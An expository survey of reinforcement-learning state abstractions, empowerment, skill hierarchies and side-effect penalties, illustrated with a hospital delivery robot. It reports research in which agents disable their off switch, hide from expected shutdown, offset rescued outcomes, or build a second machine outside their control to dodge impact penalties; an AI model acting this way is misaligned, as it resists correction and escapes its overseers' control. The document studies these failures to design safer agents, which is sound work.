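I is mutual information, measured in bits. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference, and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably produce any of N distinguishable outcomes.

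In the original version, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Both versions use the maximization only to score the state, not to predict what anyone will do there.

With no chance involved in the hospital example, a state's empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the robot can reach.

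| State | States reachable in one step | Bits | States reachable in two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | T, H, W | 1.58 | T, K | 1 |
| W | K | 0 | T, K | 1 |
| K | T, K | 1 | T, K | 1 |
| H | T, K | 1 | T, K | 1 |
| T | T | 0 | T | 0 |

Empowerment separates T from K because T is a dead end for the robot. It uses no reward or feature for the garden and doesn't account for the gardener's own options. H and K have the same score, and over two steps S and W have that score too.

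The designer still has to choose what counts as an outcome. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that matter. With a sensor that records only "delivered", the robot has zero bits in K, H and T, because nothing it does there can change the reading.

### Forward and backward representations

A single number is a poor basis for groups, since two states can offer equally many outcomes and have none in common. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, by Mahsa Bastankhah, Sophie Broderick and Benjamin Eysenbach, derives fuller descriptions of states from the same objective. Here the agent chooses a skill z, which is a whole policy. An observer sees the starting state s₀ and a later state s⁺, taken at a random moment, with earlier moments more likely. Empowerment is the most that s⁺ can reveal about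 the skill:

E(s₀) = the largest I(z; s⁺ | s₀), over all probability distributions on the skills

Methods that train such skills usually include a discriminator, a neural network that estimates which skill, z, the agent used. Bastankhah and colleagues write its estimate as q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺)). The forward representation, φ, contains the information the discriminator needs about the starting state, s₀, and the backward representation, ψ, contains the information it needs about the later state, s⁺. The theory assumes that the discriminator is optimal and that both representations are minimal. Minimal means that two states share a representation exactly when replacing one with the other never changes the estimate.

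The forward representation merges states that give the agent the same control over its future. The theorem requires that every action in one state has a counterpart in the other with exactly the same probabilities of next states, and vice versa. The counterpart can be a different action. If button A means "jump" and B means "crouch" in one version of a game, and the buttons are swapped in another, the representation merges the two versions.

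The proof relies on the fact that maximising empowerment rules out skills that blend other skills. A skill that jumped in one version and crouched in the other would lead to a blend of the futures from always jumping and always crouching. That blend is harder to identify than either consistent skill, so the best distribution over skills gives it no weight. The consistent skills lead to the same futures from both states, so the discriminator's estimate is the same for both.

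Successor representations don't guarantee this, because they depend on how the data-gathering policy behaves in each state. If the hospital robot takes g in H but w in K, the distance between their rows is 20, although the robot has the same options in both. Under the theorem, H and K share a forward representation whatever the robot has been doing, because g leads to T and the other two actions lead to K from either state, whether or not the robot has just frightened a patient.

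The backward representation merges states that the agent reaches in the same ways. For two states to merge, it must be true from every starting state that either neither can be reached or every policy visits them in the same ratio. Bastankhah and colleagues give the example of a spot beside a door that is open or locked with equal probability. The same actions lead to the spot whether the door is open or locked, so the two states share a backward representation. Their forward representations differ because the agent can do more when the door is open.

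H and K are the reverse case. An observer who knows that the robot started at S and finds it in H can infer that it cut through the ward. If the observer finds it in K, the robot may have gone outside. The best distribution must include a skill that goes outside, because no other skill reaches W. Every such skill passes through K and never through H, so the two states lead to different estimates and have different backward representations.

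Of the groupings so far, this one comes closest to recording what the robot did to the patient. But the record lasts only while the robot is in H, because the backward representation of K is the same however the robot reached K.

In practice, most methods use the same representation for the forward and backward roles. Bastankhah and colleagues studied a small example where they could compute the best skills exactly. When they forced two states with the same forward representation to share a backward representation too, empowerment at the starting state fell from 0.69 to 0.

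### What the agent neither affects nor is affected by

For its main result, which concerns irrelevant detail, the paper divides each state into three parts. The controllable part, such as the robot's position, responds to the agent's actions. The relevant background, such as whether a lift is working, doesn't respond to them but affects the controllable part. The irrelevant background neither responds to the agent's actions nor affects the controllable part. It includes a television in the waiting room and the pain of a patient whom the robot can't help and who doesn't get in its way.

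Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one of the best distributions of skills contains only skills that ignore the irrelevant background. The background changes by itself, so its later value doesn't help identify which skill the agent used. Reacting to it doesn't widen the agent's range of futures either. For any skill that reacts to the background, another skill ignores it and reveals at least as much through its controllable outcomes.

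Other distributions that vary with the irrelevant background may be just as good. The researchers need further assumptions to conclude that both representations ignore it. Among policies that lead to the same visits, the agent must choose one whose actions depend as little as possible on the state. The background must also be able to change from any value to any other. Throughout the theory, the researchers assume that the agent observes the full state.

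Keeping everything relevant is harder than dropping what is irrelevant. The paper describes two states that the agent reaches in the same ways, each with three actions. In both states, one action always leads to a state J and another always leads to a state L. The third leads to J with probability 0.2 in one state and 0.5 in the other. The best skills never use the third action because its outcome is the hardest to predict, so both representations merge the two states. An overseer therefore can't tell from either representation how risky the third action is.

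When the later state comes exactly n steps after the start, backward representations do keep every relevant difference under two conditions. The relevant part of the world must be deterministic, and for any two of its states there must be a third from which the agent can reach both in n steps. The later state then identifies the skill. The hospital is deterministic but fails the second condition. H can be reached only from S, in one step, and K is at least two steps from S, so no state can reach both in the same number of steps.

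### Tests with noise

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the predictions on a point moving through a maze, a simulated four-legged robot, and a simulated kitchen seen through camera images. They added random noise that the agent couldn't influence and that didn't influence the agent. They used METRA to learn the skills. This existing method has a single representation for both roles, so the experiments test the effect of noise but not the difference between forward and backward.

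In all three environments, the learned representation was at least roughly a thousand times more sensitive to the real variables than to the noise. Agents that learned new tasks from it earned substantially more reward than agents that learned from the raw, noisy states. In the maze, a simple linear formula recovered the point's coordinates almost perfectly from the representation. The representation also ignored kinds of noise that hadn't occurred in training. Much larger networks ignored the noise too, though their training didn't force them to, which suggests that the minimality assumptions are only a minor limitation in practice.

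The researchers also ran two rival methods in mazes with added noise. AC-State learns by predicting the first action the agent took on its way from one observation to another. It ignored the noise when the policy that gathered the data mostly ignored it, but captured more of the noise as that policy reacted to it more. An agent maximizing empowerment gathers its own data, so it doesn't need someone else to choose a suitable policy.

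The other rival method was Deep Bisimulation for Control, which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained with videos playing in the background. Its encoder was mostly insensitive to noise that was independent from moment to moment, but much more sensitive to noise that was correlated over time. Its prediction model had learned to forecast the correlated noise, so two situations that differed only in noise appeared to have different futures. This is a flaw in the learned approximation rather than in exact bisimulation.

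Bisimulation's dependence on reward, by contrast, is part of its definition. When the researchers changed the reward so that only the point's horizontal position mattered, the encoder became far less sensitive to its vertical position, although the agent controlled both equally well. They present these runs as a test of assumptions rather than a contest, and say that bisimulation may do as well or better when the task is known in advance. This dependence matters most to an overseer when a concern comes up after training. An encoder trained on the horizontal reward may not retain the vertical position, so a monitor that reads its codes could fail to detect that the point has drifted somewhere it shouldn't be.

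## How do multi-step skills divide the world into regions?

So far the hospital robot has chosen one action at a time. People usually describe what a robot does in larger pieces, such as "deliver the medicine", and a planner that works with those pieces has fewer decisions to look ahead over. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the standard definition of such a piece, which they called an option. It has three parts:

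- a starting set, which contains the states where the agent can begin the option
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. Usually, an agent follows an option until it stops and only then chooses another. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* also uses this convention.

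### Planning with options

A "deliver" option for the hospital robot can start in S or W, where the medicine is still on board, and stops in T, H or K. To plan with it, the robot needs to know what the option earns, where it ends and how long it takes. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use two quantities for this:

R(s, o) = the expected discounted reward earned while option o runs from state s

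F(s, o, s′) = Σ γᵗ × (the probability that o stops in s′ after exactly t steps)

The value of choosing an option then has almost the same form as the value of choosing an action:

Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + Σ F(s, o, s′) V(s′)

The sum no longer has a discount factor in front of it, because F already includes it. If the option's policy takes the outside route from S, the option lasts two steps, earns 0.9 and has F = 0.9² = 0.81 for K. If the policy cuts through the ward, the option lasts one step, earns 1 and has F = 0.9 for H. The delivered states are all worth 0, so the totals are 0.9 and 1, the same as for the single actions r and w.

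The new model is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. It still has all the original states, but its entry for the outside route lists only S and K, so it doesn't record that the robot passed through W.

### Finding useful options

Designers can write options by hand, but much of the research is about discovering them automatically. One way is to find bottlenecks, such as doorways, that connect otherwise separate parts of the world. *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (Evans, 2023) treats the states as a network and divides it into regions that are well connected inside but weakly connected to each other. Each skill moves the agent from one region to another. Repeating the division at several scales gives a hierarchy in which longer skills are made up of shorter ones.

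Another approach uses eigenvectors of the successor representation, the matrix of expected future visits. A corridor of four cells can illustrate the steps. An agent moves left or right with equal probability, and stays where it is if it bumps into an end wall.

1. The agent learns the successor representation of this random walk.
2. It computes the eigenvectors, which are patterns of values that the matrix only rescales. One gives every cell the same value and is no use. The next gives the cells, from left to right, the values 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65.
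3. It uses this pattern as a temporary reward. Each move earns the value of the new cell minus the value of the old one, so moving left from the last cell earns 0.38, then 0.54, then 0.38.
4. It learns the policy that earns the most of this reward, which is to keep going left.
5. It adds a stopping rule. In the leftmost cell no action can earn anything more, so the option stops there. It can start in the other three cells.

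The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so reversing it gives a second option that ends at the right-hand wall. In a grid with four rooms, the corresponding two "eigenoptions" lead to diagonally opposite corners, which a randomly wandering agent would take a long time to reach. Later eigenvectors tend to give shorter options. There can be twice as many eigenoptions as states, and the theory doesn't determine how many to keep. A variant called covering options connects only the two states at the extremes of the pattern, recomputes the pattern with the new options included, and repeats.

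Eigenoptions are good for exploring, but each one divides the world crudely, into the places where it stops and everywhere else. The proof that every eigenoption has somewhere to stop also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The hospital robot can't, because it can never leave T.

### Symbols for where skills start and end

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) took an agent's options as given and asked which groups of states the agent needs in order to plan with them.

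A plan of option 1 followed by option 2 is certain to run only if every state the agent might start in belongs to option 1's starting set, and every state where option 1 might end belongs to option 2's starting set. Longer plans need the same check between each option and the next. Konidaris and colleagues prove that these checks are necessary and sufficient, so a planner needs names for the starting sets and a way to work out where each option can end. Each name is a symbol with a test that the agent can run to check whether its current state is in the set.

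Consider a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. It has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key, and using it. To plan with these skills, the robot only needs to know whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The same four facts work in a small grid, a much larger grid, and a real room seen through a robot's sensors.

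The planning rules can be short enough for anyone to read. Konidaris and colleagues give one for opening a door:

- **OpenDoor can start when:** DoorUnlocked and DoorClosed are true.
- **Afterwards:** DoorClosed is false.

Planning is simplest when each option ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. The options then form a graph, with an arrow from one option to another if the second can start everywhere the first can end. Small variations in where an option ends don't matter if they never affect which option can come next. For instance, a robot hand may stop slightly to the left or right of a button depending on where it came from, but it can press the button either way. Larger variations require the designer to split the option. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms from different places, so it becomes a separate option for each door.

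To test this, Konidaris and colleagues built symbols by hand for a simulated playroom described by 33 continuous numbers. The goal is to make a toy monkey cry out, which requires turning on the music, turning off the light and throwing a ball at a bell. Using these symbols, a standard planner found a solution in milliseconds. They also built a robot that learned its own symbols from sensor data, including one for an open cupboard door, which it needed in order to fetch a bottle from inside.

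Learned symbols are harder to read than "DoorClosed", a name chosen by a person, because a learned symbol is only a set of states and a test for membership in it. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022), a plate-handling robot learned symbols that each mixed the positions of several plates, so a person had to combine several symbols to find out where the blue plate was. A skill for moving a green vial had 12 alternative starting conditions, which covered different positions of the red and yellow vials. A planner can easily use such symbols and conditions, but an overseer would have to decode them first.

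### Splitting regions by what they can reach

Konidaris and colleagues start from finished skills, but GARA (Goal Abstraction via Reachability Analysis) learns the regions and the skills together. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) describes the method, which divides the state space into regions and uses each region as a possible goal. A high-level policy picks the target region, and a low-level policy tries to reach it.

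Let Rₖ(G, G′) be the set of states where the agent can end up if it starts in region G and spends k steps trying to reach region G′. The regions should satisfy one condition for every pair:

Rₖ(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or Rₖ(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅

Either every state in G leads to the target or none does. If only some do, the algorithm splits G. In one maze, the policy "go right" leads to one target from the upper part of a region and to another from the lower part, so the algorithm splits the two parts into separate regions.

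A fuller account of the algorithm, *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, points out that a similar condition makes the grouping a kind of bisimulation, with attempts to reach a region in place of single actions. The algorithm begins with the whole state space as one region and first separates the states it has visited often from the rest. It then repeats the following steps:

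1. The agent tries to reach target regions, and a neural network learns to predict where it will be after k steps.
2. Once the network's error has settled, a verification tool called Ai2 takes a whole starting region as input. It computes a set that contains every end state the network would predict from there.
3. If nearly all of this set lies inside the target, the algorithm marks the region as able to reach it. If nearly all of it lies outside, the algorithm marks the region as unable to.
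4. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the region in half along one dimension and checks each half.

The designer chooses the thresholds for "nearly all". This choice matters to an overseer because a small share of the predicted end states can lie outside the target without causing a split, and some of those states might be in a flower bed. The regions also depend on the agent's current skill. If a clumsy robot fails to get through a doorway from one side of a room, that side may become a separate region even though a better robot could get through from there.

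Zadem and colleagues tested GARA in a U-shaped maze where a state consists of the agent's position and velocity. Over 20 runs, its success rate came close to that of an agent with regions designed by hand. HIRO, an established method that uses individual states as goals, didn't learn to solve the maze in the same time. In one run, GARA identified a region where the agent is in the top-left corner and moving right, which is a good position for getting round the bend. The researchers call these regions interpretable, and a person can draw them in a maze with four variables, but they didn't test whether the drawings help anyone predict what the agent will do.

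GARA works poorly when its first, very large regions are too far away for the low-level policy to reach. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024), in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, therefore added a middle level that chooses nearer subgoals on the way. They tested the new system, STAR, on a simulated four-legged robot in three tasks: a maze, a maze with a barrier that opens when the robot looks at a camera, and a chasm that the robot must bridge with a movable block. GARA couldn't solve even the plain maze. Averaged over ten runs, STAR learned faster and succeeded more often than four other methods.

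The robot's state has 30 dimensions, but STAR's higher levels received only the two to five that the researchers selected for each task, and the algorithm can split regions only along those. In the plain maze, they were the horizontal coordinates. In the chasm task, they also included height, because without it a robot on the bridge and a robot at the bottom of the pit could share a region.

The theory for both systems assumes a deterministic world. With a suitable final region, a finite number of splits produces regions that satisfy the condition along an optimal route. For a task whose reward is minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.9, the loss in value is then at most 10 × (kR + B), where R is the farthest the agent can move in one step and B is the greatest distance between two states in the same goal region. Smaller regions reduce B but leave kR unchanged, so the bound does not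 guarantee a perfect policy, however finely the algorithm divides the space.

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) restricts the high-level planner to subgoals that the agent can reach in a single high-level step. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) computes two sets of regions for each move, one contained in the true set of reachable regions and one containing it. The larger set is the useful one for an overseer, because if it leaves out the garden, the robot can't end up there. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) can split a region into irregular shapes instead of boxes, but it splits regions where estimates of value vary. The grouping therefore depends on the reward again, and the method may not separate two states with equal value. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned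 Subset Relations*, presented in 2026, learns an ordering of goals from concrete to abstract, so that an agent can aim for either an exact situation or a broad class of them.

### Regions that people choose

A person can also draw the regions, which lets them put their own knowledge directly into the agent's plans. In Jothimurugan and colleagues' method, the user marks subgoal regions, which don't have to cover the whole state space, and the agent learns options for getting from one to another. In their main example, a robot drives through a building and the regions are the doorways between rooms. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (2025) also has the agent plan over a simplified model supplied by an expert, which lets it handle new tasks without further training.

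But what happens next may depend on the agent's exact state within a region. Suppose the robot can't reverse. If it stands in a doorway facing right, it can easily drive to the next doorway on the right, but the same trip takes much more effort if it faces left. Both situations belong to one region, so the region alone doesn't determine how much effort the option will take or how likely it is to succeed, and the abstract process is not Markov. Adding a region for every heading won't help, because there are infinitely many headings.

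Jothimurugan and colleagues handle this by computing the best and worst outcome of each option over all the states in a region, then planning for the worst. Let ε be the largest gap between the best and worst value of F, let n be the number of regions, and suppose the rewards don't vary within a region. If nε is below 1 − γ, the plan's value falls short of the best possible plan over the same options by at most

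nε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − nε))

This guarantee weakens quickly. With nine regions, γ = 0.9 and a gap of only 0.001, the bound on the loss is 0.99, which is nearly all of the reward in a task that gives a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Actual losses may be far smaller, and the researchers use the bound mainly to advise choosing regions whose states behave alike. For practical use, they wrote a second algorithm that alternates between planning and re-estimating what each option does under the current plan. It has no such guarantee, but it outperformed several existing methods. A version that did not account for variation within regions did poorly.

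*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) uses an abstract model that keeps track of the previous region as well as the current one, because the previous region limits where the agent can have entered. For example, a robot that came into a room from the north is probably near the north door. The paper also requires every transition in the abstract model to be "realizable", meaning that some option can reproduce it in the detailed world with high enough probability and in few enough steps. Under this condition, a good abstract plan translates into a nearly optimal detailed one. The paper's learning algorithm can correct overoptimistic rewards in the abstract model, but it can't redraw the regions, so anything left out by the person who drew them stays missing.

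Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) also plan over rooms in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. They give statistical guarantees for each room's policy and for the quality of the abstraction. These guarantees cover how well the abstract model predicts performance on the specified task, but not effects that the task leaves out.

### The hospital as a set of skills

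If "deliver" is the robot's only option, its planning rule is short. The option can start when the medicine is on board, and afterwards the medicine has arrived. T, H and K all count as "delivered", and the rule is correct for every route.

If we add a "pick flowers" option, it can start only in K or H, because there is nothing to pick once the garden is trampled. Its policy takes action g, the only way into the garden, and it stops in T. The planner now has to account for whether the garden is intact, so T separates from H and K. "Deliver" also has to be split by starting state. From W it always ends in K, so flower picking can follow. From S it may end in T, where flower picking is impossible, if the policy chooses between g and w at random.

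The robot now keeps track of the garden only because it has a use for the flowers. This still helps an overseer, because the rule for the new option shows that the garden is no longer intact afterwards.

Neither option's starting set separates H from K, since any skill that works from one also works from the other. A designer could write a "comfort the patient" option that starts only in H, but where the robot can go would give them no reason to add one.

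GARA's condition doesn't separate them either. Suppose the regions are {S, W} and {T, H, K}, and k is 1. The algorithm splits S from W, because the robot can keep the medicine on board for another step only from S. It leaves T, H and K together, because the robot stays in the same region from all three.

The memory in Cipollone and colleagues' model recovers some of the missing information. If S and W are separate regions, a robot that enters {T, H, K} from W must be in K, while one that enters from S must be in T or H. The previous region therefore shows whether the delivery was harmless, but not which harm occurred. Merging S and W into "medicine on board" removes this information.

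Longer options hide more of what happens along the way. Suppose the designer changes "deliver" so that it starts in S and stops only in K, when the robot is ready for its next job. The robot can go through the ward, from S to H to K, or around the outside, from S to W to K. Both routes take two steps and end in the state "delivered, nothing harmed", but the ward route earns a reward of 1 and the outside route earns 0.9. An overseer who received only each option's start, end, duration and reward would see two successful deliveries, with the better score going to the one that frightened a patient. A summary of the subgoals the robot had reached would also leave out the fright, because it happened on the way to a subgoal.

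## What changes when states are judged by the goals they leave attainable?

An option describes one thing an agent can do next. Two measures from research on side effects compare states by everything the agent could still do from them, including things nobody has asked for. A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task doesn't call for, such as a trampled garden. Designers can't list every side effect in the reward, so both measures add a general penalty for actions that change what remains possible. Relative reachability counts the states the agent can still reach, while attainable utility preservation measures how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

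### Counting the states that remain reachable

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide a side-effect penalty into two parts. The baseline is a state to compare with, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure, D, gives the difference between the actual state and the baseline. At each step the agent receives

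R(s, a) − λ D(actual next state; baseline state)

The weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a deviation. A household robot should take a few extra seconds to walk around a vase, but it should still break eggs when someone has ordered an omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds but smaller than the reward for making the omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would also forbid breaking the eggs.

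One simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Let Reach(s, x) be the highest probability of ever getting from s to x. The measure is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with a small grid called Box, in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. The agent can push the box back after the longer route, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so neither route allows an exact return to the baseline. Both routes get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short one.

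Relative reachability instead counts every state that the agent could have reached from the baseline s′ but can't reach from the actual state s:

D(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

Here n is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is somewhere else, so the route that pushes it into the corner now gets a larger penalty than the one that pushes it aside.

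This undiscounted version penalizes only irreversible changes, the same distinction used in reversibility labels for software agents. A discounted version counts a state k steps away as γᵏ, so it also penalizes changes that take a while to undo. Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalizing a loss of empowerment, but if an action makes one state unreachable and another reachable, empowerment can stay the same and the agent receives no penalty.

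### What would have happened otherwise

The starting state is the easiest baseline to specify, but it makes the agent responsible for every change, including those it didn't cause. In a grid called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

Comparing the current state with a world where the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a grid called Vase, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

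*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which starts from the previous state and compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step. Each action therefore incurs a penalty only once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed harms, the agent also has to imagine doing nothing for some time after each branch. Otherwise, putting a vase on a conveyor belt would incur no penalty, because the vase is still whole one step later.

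Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that some offsetting is good. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks something over. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot once for opening the door, whether or not the robot then closes it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, the baseline at every moment is a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A baseline such as "follow the road" would fix this, but someone has to write one for each task.

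### From states to goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with auxiliary rewards, which are rewards for goals other than the task. The attainable utility of a goal is the most value the agent could get for it from where it stands. Let Qᵢ be the action values for auxiliary reward i, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. *Conservative Agency* gives these formulas:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

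SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Without the scale, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty, even though it wouldn't change what the agent can do. This choice of scale requires positive auxiliary rewards.

Judging states by the goals they leave attainable could help if different goals depend on many of the same things. For example, broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce most kinds of widget, probably including the kind the designers really want. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

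The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming more capable. To justify this, Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. Hiding would raise its attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In a test with an off switch and an inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. They add that penalizing any change can also stop an agent from improving things.

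Both measures are cases of one formula:

D(s; s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

The sum runs over sources of value x, each with a weight wₓ. In relative reachability, the sources are the states, Vₓ(s) is the reachability of x from s, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. In attainable utility, the sources are the auxiliary rewards and f takes the absolute value. The sources and f can be chosen independently, so a designer could also use states as the sources and penalize gains as well as losses.

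In both cases V describes the agent's own abilities, not those of the patient or the gardener. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a resulting loophole. An agent penalized for gaining power can build a second machine outside its control. The second machine's abilities don't count as the agent's own, so the penalty no longer has much effect.

### The hospital robot's penalties

The hospital robot has no "do nothing" action, so suppose the designer uses r as the baseline. From S, r leads to W, and from W the robot can reach W itself, K and T.

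| Move from S | Next state | Reachable from there | Lost, compared with W | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | T | T | W, K | 0.4 |
| w | H | H, K, T | W | 0.2 |
| r | W | W, K, T | nothing | 0 |

The garden route has twice the penalty of the ward route, and the robot goes outside whenever λ exceeds 0.5. But the fright doesn't affect this result. The ward route is penalized by 0.2 only because the robot can no longer be outside with the medicine undelivered, a state nobody wants anyway.

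The correction for delayed effects nearly removes even this penalty. If the robot imagines taking r forever after each move, with γ = 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.02 for the ward and 0.22 for the garden, because H and W both lead to K one step later. The robot then goes outside only if λ exceeds 5. The result also depends on the baseline. If the robot could wait in S and compared each move with waiting, the penalty would be 0.8 for g and 0.4 each for w and r. Going outside would make H unreachable, so the measure would penalize the robot for giving up its chance to frighten the patient.

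The designer can use auxiliary rewards to specify what to preserve. Suppose the first one gives a reward of 1 for every move that ends with the garden intact. From S, its value is 10 for both w and r, and 0 for g. The scale is 10, so the penalty is λ for g and 0 for w. At any positive weight, the robot now prefers the ward, worth 1, to the outside route, worth 0.9. Protecting only the garden therefore makes the fright certain, as the direct penalty for trampling the garden did.

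Now add a second auxiliary reward, which pays 1 for every move that ends with the patient asleep.

| Action at S | Value for the garden | Value for the patient | PENALTY | Worth to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 − 0.5λ |
| w | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 − 0.05λ |
| r | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |

The robot goes outside only if λ exceeds 2, whatever the discount factor. Going through the ward avoids a delay and gains the robot 1 − γ in task reward, but the fright carries a penalty of λ(1 − γ)/2 because it takes away one step out of two long futures. As γ rises and the robot becomes more patient, both amounts shrink in the same proportion.

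As with the direct penalties, a harm that the model records for only one step adds little to the total penalty, so the designer needs a large weight. Turner and colleagues used a default weight of 0.67 in their experiments, and with that weight the hospital robot would still go through the ward. In their grids, a weight λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every attainable utility to zero, which made the penalty equal to the scale and left a reward of 1 − λ. The hospital robot avoids this problem only because its baseline already delivers the medicine.

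Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be very narrow. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight while the agent runs and replace the auxiliary action values with scores from any evaluator, such as a smaller language model.

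### Tests in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure with a simple learning agent, over 20 runs each. They scored results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. In Sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines. In Box, the simple unreachability measure scored 0 with every baseline, while the other two measures came close to 1. In Vase, the discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline and did well with the stepwise one.

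For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score, which the agent never saw. The tests therefore show that a good weight exists for these grids, but they don't show that a designer who doesn't yet know the side effects could find it.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids, each with one thing the agent should avoid: wedging a crate in a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling its off switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on the belt (Offset), and blocking a moving pallet (Interference).

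| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, without a model for looking ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, charging only for losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
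| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

In the table, "Yes" means the agent achieved the best available outcome. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and each of those choices also made the attainable-utility agent fail a grid. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five grids if it used their baseline and penalized absolute changes, so the table is better evidence about those choices than about whether to count states or goals.

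The second row shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and γ is 0.996, as in the experiments. Disabling the switch now gives a total of 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it gives 249, so a one-step comparison finds a difference of only 1. An agent that imagines doing nothing until the shutdown finds a difference of almost 250.

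The auxiliary rewards in these tests were random numbers assigned to states and contained no information about crates or people. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, but five were enough. They take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together, at least in worlds of a few dozen states.

### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley wrote in their benchmark paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), that both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and can destroy fragile green patterns in the process.

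Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to this game, which has billions of states. Random rewards for individual states would have been far too hard to learn, so they let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They trained a second network for a million steps to learn the action values for this reward. During the main training, they added the penalty and gradually raised its weight from 0.001 to 0.1. This version normalizes the penalty only by dividing it by the number of auxiliary rewards.

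The side-effect score was the transport distance between the green cells at the end and the green cells as they would have been without the agent. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

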